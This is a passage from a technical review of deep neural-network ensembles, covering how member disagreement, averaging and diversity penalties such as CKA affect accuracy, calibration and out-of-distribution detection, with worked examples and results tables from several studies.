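Accuracy is still 80%. But both members are right on 64% of images and both wrong on 4%, so

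$$\mathrm{NLL} = -0.64\ln 0.8 - 0.04\ln 0.2 - 0.32\ln 0.5 = 0.429$$

$$\mathrm{ECE} = 0.68 \times |0.941 - 0.8| + 0.32 \times |0.5 - 0.5| = 0.096$$

NLL improves because the ensemble now separates easy images from hard ones, but ECE gets worse because the ensemble's confidence doesn't rise when two independent cues agree.

We now add pictures of toads, for which each cue points to "cat" or "dog" at random. Members that share a cue have a confidence of 0.8 on every image, so their confidence cannot separate toads from cats and dogs, and the AUROC is 0.5. Members that use different cues disagree on half of the toads but on only 32% of the cats and dogs. If we pick a toad and a cat or dog at random, the ensemble is less confident about the toad in 34% of pairs and equally confident about both in 50%. Counting ties as half gives an AUROC of 0.59.

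In this example, using different cues therefore improves NLL and OOD detection but worsens ECE and leaves accuracy unchanged. If the ensemble gave 0.94 instead of 0.8 whenever the cues agree, ECE would fall to zero and AUROC would stay the same, because AUROC depends only on how the inputs rank.

### How much should members disagree?

Two networks that are each wrong on 10% of inputs could disagree on anywhere from 0% to 20% of them. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, found that when two networks are trained on the same data with different random seeds, their disagreement rate is usually close to their error rate. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and photographs of house numbers, the error rate was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement rate. Measuring disagreement doesn't require labels, so it can be used to estimate a network's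 error on unlabelled data.

They explain the match by calibration. Imagine repeating the training many times, and let $q_k$ be the share of runs that predict class $k$ for some input. Two random runs disagree with probability

$$1 - \sum_k q_k^2$$

If these vote shares are calibrated, class $k$ is correct with probability $q_k$. A random run also predicts class $k$ with probability $q_k$, so it is wrong with probability $1 - \sum_k q_k^2$, which is also the probability that two runs disagree. For example, if 70% of runs predict "cat" and 30% predict "dog", two runs disagree 42% of the time. If 70% of such images show cats and 30% show dogs, a single run is wrong 42% of the time.

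The theorem requires only a weaker condition, class-aggregated calibration, which pools all classes and inputs. For example, among all cases where 30% of runs vote for a class, that class must be correct 30% of the time.

The result implies that runs should disagree as often as they are wrong. Their vote shares are underconfident on average if they disagree more often than that, and overconfident if they disagree less often. The ratio of disagreement to error, which Fort and colleagues use as a measure of diversity, should then be 1 rather than as high as possible. By this standard, the networks that Jiang and colleagues trained on the same data disagreed slightly too little.

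Members with independent errors would disagree too much for the ensemble's confidence to match its accuracy. Suppose there are two classes and each run is wrong on its own random 5% of images. Two runs then disagree on 9.5% of images, almost twice their error rate. The majority of a large number of runs is always right but gets only about 95% of the votes, so the ensemble is underconfident.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, accept the theorem but question its usefulness. They show that the expected disagreement equals the error rate predicted by the ensemble's own probabilities. Calibration in this strong sense means that predicted and actual error match, so the theorem's conclusion follows almost immediately. The conclusion also holds for a single network if we draw its predictions at random from its probabilities. The disagreement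 rate in the theorem therefore measures total uncertainty, including noise in the data, rather than epistemic uncertainty alone.

Their main practical objection is that the method is circular. To know whether disagreement equals error on a new dataset, we need to know whether the ensemble is calibrated there, and checking that requires labels, which would let us measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to the final version of their paper.

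One could avoid the problem by assuming that calibration carries over to new data. Jiang and colleagues found some support for this when they trained networks on one style of image, such as photographs, and tested them on others, such as cartoons and sketches. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, disagreement approximately matched error in all but three combinations of styles. But Kirsch and Gal found that deep ensembles become less well calibrated as their members disagree more, even on familiar data, so the estimate is least reliable on the inputs where a warning would be most useful.

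The theorem also concerns vote shares, while most ensembles average probabilities. The two can be miscalibrated in opposite directions. When the two cues in the earlier example agree, both members vote for the same animal, so the vote share is 100%. The accuracy is 94%, so the vote share is overconfident and the averaged probability of 0.8 is underconfident.

### Why averaging calibrated members gives underconfidence

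An ensemble's confidence, meaning its highest class probability, cannot exceed the average confidence of its members. The ensemble averages the probabilities that its members assign to each class, and no member assigns any class more than its own top probability. If the members disagree about the top class, the ensemble's confidence is strictly lower than their average confidence.

Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, derive a surprising consequence. Suppose that the members and the ensemble are all calibrated, in the sense that average confidence equals accuracy. Then

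$$\text{ensemble accuracy} = \text{ensemble confidence} \le \text{average member confidence} = \text{average member accuracy}$$

So if the members are calibrated and the ensemble is more accurate than they are on average, the ensemble must be underconfident. In the two-cue example, accuracy doesn't rise, but average confidence still falls from 0.8 to 0.704, and this drop of 0.096 accounts for the entire ECE.

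Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, observed this underconfidence in real networks. They used temperature scaling, which divides a network's class scores by a constant $T$ before the softmax, lowering confidence when $T$ is above 1 and raising it when $T$ is below 1. When they chose a separate $T$ for each member, the members were close to calibrated but their average was underconfident.

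Their remedy is to average first and calibrate afterwards:

$$p_c^{\text{cal}} = \frac{\bar p_c^{\,1/T}}{\sum_j \bar p_j^{\,1/T}}$$

Setting $T = 0.5$ changes a probability of 0.8 to $0.64/0.68 = 0.94$ and leaves 0.5 unchanged. This reduces the two-cue ensemble's ECE to 0 and lowers its NLL further, from 0.429 to 0.374. The diverse ensemble already had better information, but averaging made its predictions underconfident.

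Climate forecasts show the same problem. McAfee and Barnes (2025), in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, trained ensembles of 100 networks on simulated climate data to predict El Niño and La Niña, the warm and cool phases of the tropical Pacific, up to 24 months ahead. The individual networks were well calibrated. The ensembles were more accurate than their best member at every forecast length, but their NLL and Brier score were worse for forecasts of up to about three months. Temperature scaling after averaging effectively corrected this.

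Part of the problem came from training each network on all 24 forecast lengths at once. With a separate ensemble for each length, NLL and Brier score no longer got worse, but the ensembles were still miscalibrated.

### Overconfident members benefit from averaging

Neural networks are often overconfident, and the loss of confidence from averaging then works in the ensemble's favour. Suppose that the members in the two-cue example are still right on 80% of images but give their chosen animal 0.94 instead of 0.8:

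| Members' confidence | Same cue | Different cues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | NLL 0.500, ECE 0 | NLL 0.429, ECE 0.096 |
| 0.94 | NLL 0.615, ECE 0.141 | NLL 0.374, ECE 0 |

The overconfident members are individually worse on both measures, but when they use different cues they form the better ensemble, because averaging removes their excess confidence.

Data from *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (Fredsgaard and Schmidt, 2025) fit this pattern. They trained ensembles of four or eight networks on four tasks, once with weight decay tuned for a single network and once with none. The table shows the ECE of the average single network and of the ensemble.

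| Task | Tuned: single | Tuned: ensemble | No weight decay: single | No weight decay: ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.012 | 0.009 | 0.058 | 0.018 |
| Molecule graphs | 0.042 | 0.034 | 0.143 | 0.105 |
| Forest cover types | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| News articles | 0.045 | 0.020 | 0.103 | 0.029 |

In every task, averaging lowered ECE more when the networks had no weight decay and were poorly calibrated. A large drop in ECE may therefore be due more to the members' poor calibration than to the value of their diversity. The ensembles of poorly calibrated networks still had a higher ECE than the tuned ensembles.

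Fredsgaard and Schmidt's main argument is that developers should tune the ensemble as a whole, because the best settings for one network need not be the best for a group. They tested this in three ways:

- Weight decay. In three of the four tasks, the ensemble did best with weaker weight decay than a single network. On CIFAR-10, using the ensemble's preferred setting lowered ECE from 0.009 to 0.006. For forest cover types, it lowered the error rate from 3.31% to 3.16% but raised ECE from 0.001 to 0.004.
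- Temperature. Scaling each CIFAR-10 member separately improved the members' calibration but made the ensemble's worse. Choosing one temperature for the whole ensemble improved calibration in three tasks, mostly by modest amounts, but could harm it for molecule graphs.
- Early stopping. Developers often stop training when performance on validation data stops improving. Stopping all members when the ensemble stopped improving, rather than stopping each one separately, consistently lowered the ensemble's error rate and NLL. The ensemble's ECE improved in three tasks and held steady in the fourth.

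With joint stopping, the members trained for longer and generally became worse calibrated individually, like the overconfident members in the two-cue example. Diversity, measured by mutual information, rose for news articles, fell for forest cover types and barely changed in the other two tasks, so it doesn't seem to explain the gains.

Their paper also shows that more diversity doesn't always mean better uncertainty. On CIFAR-10, a BatchEnsemble whose members started with random signs had higher mutual information than a deep ensemble (0.106 versus 0.086), but worse NLL (0.258 versus 0.221) and ECE (0.020 versus 0.014). It was also less accurate, so some of its extra disagreement probably came from extra errors.

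### Better calibration from members that almost always agree

An ensemble can improve calibration even when its members rarely predict different classes. In *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models*, Asare (2026) trained six networks with different architectures to classify MRI scans as showing one of three kinds of brain tumour or no tumour. On 1,600 test images, each pair of networks agreed on 95.4% to 97.8% of predictions. All six misclassified the same 52 images.

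Averaging did not improve accuracy, which was 95.4% for the ensemble and 95.6% for the best single network. But the simple average had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.019, compared with 0.031 to 0.043 for the six individual networks. The disagreement rate ignores differences in probability, so averaging could change the ensemble's confidence even when the networks predict the same class.

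Much of this gain may come from correcting overconfidence that the calibration step introduced. Asare chose each network's temperature on validation images, which the networks classified with 98% to 99% accuracy. The temperatures were between 0.58 and 0.68, which raised confidence too far for the harder test images, and averaging then lowered it.

The improvement in NLL is harder to explain this way. The ensemble's NLL was 0.207, while the best single network had 0.234 after temperature scaling and 0.228 before it. Averaging therefore seems to have added some useful information about which images were difficult. But this is one ensemble, with a single training run per network, so it doesn't show that more diverse members would have done better. The test set was also too easy, since 36% of its images had a near-duplicate in the training data.

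### Does disagreement add information about unfamiliar inputs?

In the two-cue example, each member's confidence was 0.8 on every image, including the toads, so only disagreement could reveal that the toads were unfamiliar. In real ensembles, each member may also become less confident on unfamiliar inputs. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe et al., 2022) tested how much the members' disagreement adds to this signal.

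They measured the uncertainty of a set of probabilities as $U(p) = 1 - \sum_c p_c^2$, which is 0 when one class has a probability of 1. Like entropy, it splits into two parts:

$$U(\bar p) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} U(p_i)}_{\text{average member uncertainty}} + \underbrace{\sum_c \mathrm{Var}_i(p_{i,c})}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

When the two cues conflict, for example, the ensemble's uncertainty is 0.5, of which 0.32 is the members' own uncertainty and 0.18 is disagreement.

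If disagreement adds information, it should be higher on OOD inputs than on familiar ones even when the members' own uncertainty is the same. This is true in the two-cue example, where the members' own uncertainty is always 0.32 but the average disagreement is 0.058 for cats and dogs and 0.09 for toads.

Abe and colleagues compared disagreement on familiar and out-of-distribution (OOD) images in ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet, each with five members. The OOD images showed the same classes as the training data but came from newly collected test sets or other sources, or were artificially corrupted. Members disagreed more on the OOD images overall because more of those images made them individually unsure. At equal levels of member uncertainty, disagreement was almost the same on OOD and familiar images, with differences that were either a few percentage points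 at most or not statistically significant.

If the match were exact, the members' disagreement would add no information about where an image came from beyond what their average uncertainty gives. One network might still not be enough, because its uncertainty is noisier than the average over five.

### Ensembles compared with larger networks

Abe and colleagues also asked whether one larger network could provide the same benefits. They compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one wider network with nearly the same Brier score. For each image, they calculated how much the ensemble and the wider network each improved on a single ResNet-18. The two sets of improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on a newer version of its test set.

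Some correlation is inevitable because both improvements are measured from the same network's score, and an image that network gets badly wrong leaves room for both. The comparison with their controls is more informative. The per-image improvements of the ensemble and the larger network were about as similar as those of two equally good ensembles or two equally good single networks. For the Brier score summed over all classes, the disagreement term above is exactly the ensemble's gain over its average member. Abe and colleagues conclude that disagreement is mainly an estimate of how much a larger network would improve the prediction.

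Finally, Abe and colleagues tested whether ensembles do better on shifted data than their performance on familiar data predicts. Among single networks, performance on familiar data predicts performance on shifted data quite closely. They established this trend with 137 networks for CIFAR-10 and 78 for ImageNet. Ensembles did no better than the trend predicts on accuracy, NLL, Brier score or a form of calibration error. They couldn't use ECE, because a network's ECE on familiar data barely predicted its ECE on shifted data. Ensembles of mixed architectures, dropout, BatchEnsemble and MIMO also followed the trend.

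Ensembles still did better than their own members on both familiar and shifted data, and Abe and colleagues describe them as a reliable way to improve a network. Training a single network to match an ensemble isn't always easy, but Abe and colleagues claim that an equally accurate single network would handle shifted data about as well. They limit this claim to neural networks and expect it to depend on using networks large enough to fit all their training data.

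### Evidence that disagreement can help

The climate forecasts suggest that a member's own uncertainty can be misleading under shift. McAfee and Barnes trained one ensemble on the simulated years 1850 to 1949 and tested it on simulations that ran to 2098. As the simulated climate warmed, the networks' errors grew at all forecast lengths, and so did their disagreement. Yet the average member became slightly more confident in forecasts of more than about ten months.

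This does not directly contradict Abe and colleagues, because McAfee and Barnes did not compare disagreement at equal levels of member uncertainty. They report that for long forecasts, members tended to disagree more when each was more confident. Confidence and disagreement could therefore rise together even if the relationship between them stayed the same. Still, disagreement was the signal that continued to change in the right direction.

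Disagreement was only a rough warning, though, because it rose by similar amounts from all starting conditions, while accuracy fell most for forecasts that started during La Niña. McAfee and Barnes also trained two more ensembles on longer periods. On the same test years, the ensembles with more training data had less disagreement and better scores, so more diversity did not mean a better ensemble. This is expected if disagreement reflects missing knowledge.

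Recent benchmarks suggest that the value of an ensemble depends on the task. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, compared many uncertainty methods using ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet. A single network was highly competitive at selective prediction, in which a model declines to answer when it is most uncertain and is scored on how accurately it answers the rest. But a deep ensemble clearly beat it at detecting OOD images of textures and of plants and animals, which differ much more from the training data than most of Abe and colleagues' shifted images. Each ensemble member was the same size as the single network, so one larger network might have done as well.

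*Bayesian* ensembles, in which each member is a range of plausible weight settings instead of one fixed network, show a similar trade-off. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* found that Bayesian ensembles beat ordinary deep ensembles on OOD measures but did worse on familiar data once the ensembles were large enough. A developer may therefore have to choose whether uncertainty on OOD data or on familiar data matters more.

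### Does feature diversity predict any of these gains?

These studies measure diversity from the members' outputs, and none tests whether ensembles with lower CKA or less similar activation maps have better calibration or OOD detection. Gillis and Trappenberg list diversity and calibration under shift among open research directions.

The closest evidence comes from an experiment by Dereka and colleagues. Making the members' maps less similar had mixed effects on calibration and, with equal scoring, mostly little effect on OOD detection. The experiment used a training penalty to change the maps, so it did not test whether natural differences in features between ordinary ensembles predict their gains.

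A study comparing CKA with ECE would also have to account for the members' confidence. As in the two-cue example, it could find that feature diversity improves or harms calibration, depending on how confident the members were. Fitting one temperature to each ensemble after averaging would remove most of this effect.

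## Does it help to train members to represent inputs differently?

Training members to have dissimilar hidden layers can change their representations a lot, but it usually changes their predictions and the ensemble's accuracy only slightly. The largest benefit appeared when a new classifier reused the members' features for another task, but the same method brought no gain in language models. These experiments come closest to a causal test of feature diversity because the researchers change the similarity themselves instead of comparing ensembles that happen to differ in it.

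### Adding a similarity penalty

Most methods add a penalty to the usual training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, S(X, Y)$$

Here $X$ and $Y$ are two members' representations at a chosen layer, $S$ measures their similarity, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. With $\lambda = 0.1$, lowering the similarity from 0.9 to 0.4 reduces the total loss as much as lowering the task loss by 0.05.

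The choice of layer matters because members can't differ equally in every layer. Late layers have to separate the classes, and early layers detect simple patterns that almost any network needs. Smerkous and colleagues found it difficult to train ensembles with an equal penalty on every layer, so they usually penalized later layers more heavily.

Researchers also have to choose the similarity measure and the order of training. In joint training, all members train at the same time, and each learns to represent inputs differently from the others. In sequential training, the first member trains normally and each new one learns to differ from those already finished. Sequential training needs less memory, but the requirement to differ constrains only the later members.

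### Making one network hard to predict from another

Wald, Ulrich and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring new ways*, trained ResNet-34 networks on CIFAR-10 one after another. While each new network trained, they also trained a small linear layer to predict its channels from the earlier networks' channels at the same position in the image. To make the new network hard to predict, they penalized it for the share of each channel's variance that the linear layer explained, averaged over channels.

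In the earlier four-input example, member 1 encodes features $a$ and $b$, and member 2 encodes $a$ and $c$. The linear layer can predict $a$ perfectly and $c$ not at all, so the penalty is 0.5. Member 2 can lower the penalty only by no longer encoding $a$. But a feature that adds nothing to the penalty isn't necessarily new information. For example, $c$ is the product of $a$ and $b$, which member 1 already encodes.

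The penalty made the networks' middle layers almost completely dissimilar by CKA, while their early and late layers stayed more alike. Penalised networks differed more from each other than from ordinary ones, so they hadn't all converged on the same alternative solution.

The effect on the outputs was much smaller. The table shows error consistency ($\kappa$) and ensemble accuracy. A lower $\kappa$ means less overlap in errors.

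| Layer with the penalty | $\kappa$, two members | Accuracy, two members | $\kappa$, five members | Accuracy, five members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.520 | 95.44% | 0.516 | 95.94% |
| 1 | 0.456 | 95.58% | 0.484 | 96.13% |
| 3 | 0.455 | 95.54% | 0.486 | 95.98% |
| 8 | 0.454 | 95.57% | 0.468 | 96.10% |
| 13 | 0.444 | 95.75% | 0.487 | 96.03% |

If the first of two members is right on 94.7% of images, a drop in $\kappa$ from 0.52 to 0.45 means the share of images both get wrong falls from about 2.9% to 2.6%. With five members, the largest gain at any of the four layers is 19 more correct images out of 10,000, and the gain at layer 3 is smaller than the variation between training runs. Still, the penalised ensembles had higher average accuracy at every layer and every ensemble size from two to five, so there is probably a small real gain.

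Stronger penalties reduced $\kappa$ further but didn't improve the ensemble. In one test, Wald and colleagues penalised the correlation between channels at the first layer instead. The new network's accuracy fell to 84.9% and $\kappa$ fell to 0.20, but the pair was 94.9% accurate, worse than a pair of ordinary networks. The low $\kappa$ is partly an artefact, because a gap in accuracy between two members limits how high $\kappa$ can be.

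### Pushing jointly trained members apart

Smerkous and colleagues trained all members together and penalised hyperspherical energy, which rises steeply as the CKA between two members approaches 1. They also tested Stein variational gradient descent (SVGD), a method that trains a group of networks with a built-in repulsion between them, using three different measures of similarity for the repulsion. These are the results for five ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the OOD images:

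| Training | Mean CKA | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 0.955 | 96.34% | 0.0108 | 0.962 |
| SVGD, RBF kernel | 0.972 | 95.71% | 0.0119 | 0.954 |
| SVGD, mean CKA | 0.870 | 96.25% | 0.0041 | 0.961 |
| SVGD, energy | 0.816 | 96.23% | 0.0063 | 0.960 |
| Ensemble with energy penalty | 0.479 | 96.23% | 0.0059 | 0.967 |

The energy penalty halved the mean CKA, while accuracy fell by 0.11 percentage points and AUROC rose by 0.005. ECE nearly halved, but it was already low. The benefits didn't grow steadily with diversity, since the lowest ECE came from a less diverse ensemble, with a mean CKA of 0.870. Smerkous and colleagues give no margins of error for these figures, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

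On other datasets, OOD detection improved more clearly, but calibration got better on some and worse on others. On CIFAR-100, ECE fell from 0.058 to 0.039 and AUROC rose from 0.896 to 0.912, while accuracy fell from 81.8% to 80.7%. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, AUROC for detecting house numbers rose from 0.898 to 0.927, but ECE also rose, from 0.089 to 0.098. On Dirty-MNIST, which mixes ordinary handwritten digits with ambiguous ones, ECE rose from 0.013 to 0.032. The mixed calibration results are not surprising, because averaging more diverse predictions lowers confidence, which can improve or harm calibration.

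On Dirty-MNIST, two versions of SVGD produced ensembles with similar final CKA, but ECE was 0.074 when repulsion was based on mean CKA and 0.028 when it was based on energy. Final similarity therefore can't explain the difference in calibration.

The best OOD results came from a version that also trained on synthetic OOD images (random noise, lines, grids and heavily distorted training images). On CIFAR-10, AUROC rose to 0.9986. But this version also rewarded the members for being uncertain about the synthetic images, which could improve OOD detection even if all members were identical. Smerkous and colleagues don't compare it with an ordinary ensemble trained with the same reward, so their results don't show that diverse features caused the improvement.

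### Sparing what members need to share

The penalties above apply to all shared information, including the information about the class that accurate members have to share. *DICE* (2021) addresses the problem that rewarding different predictions can greatly reduce the accuracy of individual members. It penalises only the information that two members' features share beyond the class label.

Two members' features are redundant if, among inputs of the same class, one member's features help predict the other's. For example, both members' features might encode the colour of the background in pictures of cats. A separate network estimates this redundancy during training, and the members learn to reduce it. They are not penalised for both having features that distinguish cats from dogs.

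With four branches on CIFAR-100, the method raised accuracy from 76.78% to 77.51% and slightly improved NLL, but ECE after temperature scaling rose by about 60%. If the scaling came after averaging, general underconfidence probably doesn't explain the increase.

### Changing the weights instead

Some methods try to diversify members through their weights. This is less direct than diversifying their features, because members with different weights can still compute the same features.

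One example comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. In Q-learning, a network estimates the total future reward of each action, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. This favours overestimates. If two actions are both worth 10 and the network estimates 8 and 12, the highest estimate is 2 too high. Taking the average or the minimum over several networks reduces this bias, but only if the networks make different errors.

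Sheikh and Bölöni (2020), in *Preventing Value Function Collapse in Ensemble Q-Learning by Maximizing Representation Diversity*, measured CKA between two networks in a Q-learning ensemble as an agent learned a simple game. The agent scored well at two points when CKA was low and badly at two points when it was high. This is suggestive, but the four points come from one training run, and poor performance could also have made the networks more alike.

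Despite the title, their remedy doesn't act on representations. It rewards the networks for having unequal weight norms, where the norm $\ell_i$ is the overall size of network $i$'s weights. One version uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of income inequality:

$$G = \frac{\sum_i\sum_j |\ell_i - \ell_j|}{2N^2\,\bar\ell}$$

Two networks with norms of 1 and 3 have a Gini coefficient of 0.25. But rescaling the neurons of a ReLU network can change its norm without changing its output, so networks can have a high Gini coefficient even if their features don't differ.

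The regularised agents learned better, earning at least twice the reward of the others in one game and at least 50% more in another. Sheikh and Bölöni chose the best of five formulas and four strengths for each game and used five seeds, so the size of the gains is uncertain. Rewarding unequal norms may also have helped by changing how each network learned rather than by making the networks represent the game differently.

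Yunis tried a more targeted approach on MNIST-CIFAR, the dataset in which ordinary networks rely on a digit and ignore the photograph below it. Yunis trained a small network, found the three strongest input directions of each weight matrix, and prevented the next network from using them. If the columns of $V$ are the blocked directions, each update replaces the weights $W$ with

$$W\,(I - VV^\top)$$

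Suppose a network has two inputs, one from the digit and one from the photograph. If the first network's strongest direction is (1, 0), weights of (0.8, 0.6) in the next network become (0, 0.6), so the next network uses only the photograph. Yunis repeated this for up to 50 rounds, blocking more directions each time.

To test which part of the image the networks used, Yunis replaced the digit in each test image with one from the other class. In early rounds, this made nearly all predictions wrong, while replacing the photograph had no effect. In later rounds, replacing the photograph made more than 70% of predictions wrong, so the networks had come to rely on it. They also became less accurate on ordinary test images, because the photographs are harder to classify.

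Two alternatives did not make the networks use the photograph. One blocked directions while treating each weight matrix as one long list of numbers, ignoring its rows and columns. The other used Muon, an optimiser that gives weaker directions relatively more influence.

This is strong evidence that blocking can make members use different cues when one simple cue dominates. But the effect did not carry over to larger image networks. Yunis trained ten ResNet-18 networks on ten ImageNet classes, joined their features, and trained a linear classifier on them for CIFAR-100. Accuracy was 30.4% for networks with blocked directions and 29.8% for networks that differed only in random seed. CKA between members was also about the same in both groups.

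A likely reason is that blocked networks can learn the same features in other directions. For example, neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness. If one network reads only the first of two neighbouring pixels, with weights (1, 0), and the next reads only the second, with weights (0, 1), their weights are perpendicular but they use almost the same information. Yunis suggests that a network can similarly rearrange the neurons in a hidden layer and undo the change in the next layer.

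### Penalising activations instead of weights

Gillis, Spadon and colleagues (2026), in *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, compared penalties on weights with penalties on activations. They put 32 heads on one frozen network. Each head turned the network's features into a small embedding and then into class scores. In a test on handwritten digits, they measured diversity as 1 minus the mean CKA between embeddings. Diversity was 0.015 both without a penalty and when they forced the heads' embedding weights to be perpendicular. A penalty on the embeddings' activations raised it to 0.520, and AUROC for unfamiliar digits rose from 0.888 to 0.944.

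If $Z$ contains all the heads' embeddings side by side, with $N$ rows and $P$ columns, the activation penalty is

$$\Omega = \frac{1}{P}\left\lVert \frac{1}{N}Z^\top Z - I \right\rVert_F^2$$

It is zero when every column has a variance of 1 and no two columns are correlated, whether they are in the same head or different heads, so some of the benefit could come from better features in each head.

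The following results are for heads on a frozen ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, tested on near and far OOD images.

| Method | AUROC, near | AUROC, far | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads without a penalty | 0.725 | 0.758 | 0.047 |
| Heads with $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.858 | 0.912 | 0.008 |
| Heads with $\lambda = 4$ | 0.765 | 0.833 | 0.206 |
| Original network's confidence | 0.859 | 0.909 | not given |

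The heads trained with the moderate penalty did much better than the same heads without one. But they only matched the original single network's confidence at detecting OOD inputs, so the penalty mostly corrected a weakness of this kind of ensemble. Increasing $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 4 raised diversity further but worsened both OOD detection and calibration.

The penalty's benefit also depended on the network that supplied the frozen features. With a stronger network, the penalty raised AUROC on far-OOD images from 0.899 to 0.946 but left ECE almost unchanged. Gillis, Spadon and colleagues used a weaker network to compare the activation penalty with perpendicular weights. With the penalty, the heads' predictions varied about 170 times as much and ECE was lower (0.090 versus 0.135), but AUROC on near-OOD images was also lower (0.591 versus 0.644).

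### A CKA penalty improves transfer between image tasks

After blocking weight directions had failed on larger networks, Yunis penalised CKA directly. Yunis trained the ten networks one after another. Each training step picked one earlier network at random, ran the same images through it and the new network, and added their average CKA across several middle layers to the loss. Comparing the new network with all earlier ones at every step would have taken too much memory.

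The networks trained on ten ImageNet classes as before, and a linear classifier again used their joined features for CIFAR-100:

| Features | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|
| One network, four times as wide | 25.1% |
| Ten networks, different random seeds | 29.8% |
| Ten networks, blocked weight directions | 30.4% |
| Ten networks, CKA penalty | 35.7% |

The gain of 5.9 percentage points is far larger than the variation between runs (about 0.4 points), and larger than the gain from replacing the wide network with ten ordinary ones. It shows that the joined features contained more information that a linear classifier could use, which a fall in CKA alone would not show.

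It is unclear how general the gain is. The networks learned from only ten classes, which probably left many useful features unlearned. Zhang and Bottou's joined networks, trained on all of ImageNet, reached about 80% on the same task, so there may be less to gain with networks like theirs. Yunis also tried several sets of layers and penalties from 0.1 to 1,000 and reports the best combination. The test trains a new classifier, so it doesn't show whether averaging the original networks' predictions would also become more accurate.

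### Lower CKA without a change in function

Yunis then used the penalty to train six small language models on simple children's stories and tested their averaged predictions on articles from Simple English Wikipedia. The cross-entropy (lower is better) was 7.69 with the CKA penalty and 7.68 with random seeds alone. Four other versions of the penalty, such as one that compared individual tokens instead of whole sequences, scored between 7.69 and 7.72.

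The penalty did lower CKA between the models' representations. To find out why this didn't help, Yunis also compared the models' gradients, which measure how the loss would change if the activations in a layer changed. In the image networks, the penalty had made both the representations and the gradients less similar, but in the language models the gradients stayed as similar as before.

The four-input example shows how this can happen. Suppose two members both encode only $a$ and use it for their predictions, so their CKA is 1. Now add a neuron with activations $sb$ to one member and $sc$ to the other, where $s$ sets the strength, and let both last layers ignore the new neurons. CKA becomes

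$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{1}{1+s^4}$$

It falls to 0.5 for $s=1$ and to 0.012 for $s=3$, although neither member's predictions change on any input. The gradient for an ignored neuron is zero, and the gradients for $a$ are still the same in both members, so comparing gradients shows that the members still work in the same way.

A CKA penalty rewards any change that lowers CKA, and adding activity that later layers don't use may be easier than learning a new way to do the task. Yunis suspects that language models are especially likely to do this because predicting text takes up more of a model's capacity than sorting images into ten classes. The penalty also compared only 64 sequences at a time, each with a very large number of activations, which may have left many ways to lower CKA without learning anything new.

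This may not be the only reason for the lack of improvement. Yunis also rewarded differences in the predictions themselves, and separately gave extra weight to words that earlier models had predicted badly or with low confidence. A model cannot satisfy these objectives by changing only neurons that don't affect its predictions, but the cross-entropy was still between 7.65 and 7.69. Different random seeds may therefore already provide most of the useful diversity in this setting, or none of the methods may have produced the right kind.

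*Convergence Without Understanding* raises a related objection to choosing existing language models for an ensemble by their low CKA. The models it studied had more similar representations on problems they failed than on problems they solved. A low average CKA could therefore mainly reflect differences on easy problems, where an ensemble has little to gain.

### Did the differences between members cause the gains?

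The size of the effect varies greatly between experiments, but so do the comparisons and the amount of tuning:

| Experiment | Compared with | Choice of settings | Change in the main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Ordinary ensemble | Training settings tuned for single networks; four layers tested | Accuracy up by 0.04 to 0.19 points |
| Smerkous and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Ordinary ensemble | A few combinations of penalty and layer weights tried | Accuracy down by 0.11 points, ECE down by 0.005 |
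| *DICE*, CIFAR-100 | Same design without the penalty | Tuned on validation data | Accuracy up by 0.73 points |
| Yunis, image transfer | Random seeds | Best layers and strength reported | Accuracy up by 5.9 points |
| Yunis, language | Random seeds | Best layers and strength reported | No gain |

Wald and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that differences between members can improve accuracy. In their two-member ensembles, the penalised network was slightly less accurate than an ordinary second network (94.3% to 94.6%, compared with 94.7%), but the pair was more accurate than an ordinary pair. The improvement therefore came from how the two networks' predictions combined, which fits their lower error consistency. The training settings also didn't favour the penalty. However, the effect is small and known for only one architecture and one dataset.

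The cause of the much larger gain in image transfer is less certain. A CKA penalty changes each network as well as the differences between networks. It might stop a network from discarding information that isn't needed to tell the ten training classes apart, which would make its features more useful on their own. Yunis reports transfer accuracy only for the joined features. Testing each penalised network separately would show how much of the gain depends on joining their features.

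The failures are also hard to interpret. When CKA falls but the gradients and predictions stay the same, the experiment has not tested whether functionally different features help. The same applies to the earlier penalty on saliency maps, which made the maps less similar but barely changed the predictions. For a fair test, researchers have to show that training made the members use their inputs differently, for example by altering one cue at a time, as Yunis did with MNIST-CIFAR.

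Another option is to change the networks without training them to lower a similarity score, so that training does not reward trivial ways of lowering it. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) did this by perturbing networks during training and combining each one with its unperturbed copy. For most of the fine-tuned networks, the ensemble did better when the two copies were less similar, as measured by a version of CKA. Vision transformers fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 were an exception, so lower CKA did not reliably lead to a better ensemble even without a similarity penalty.
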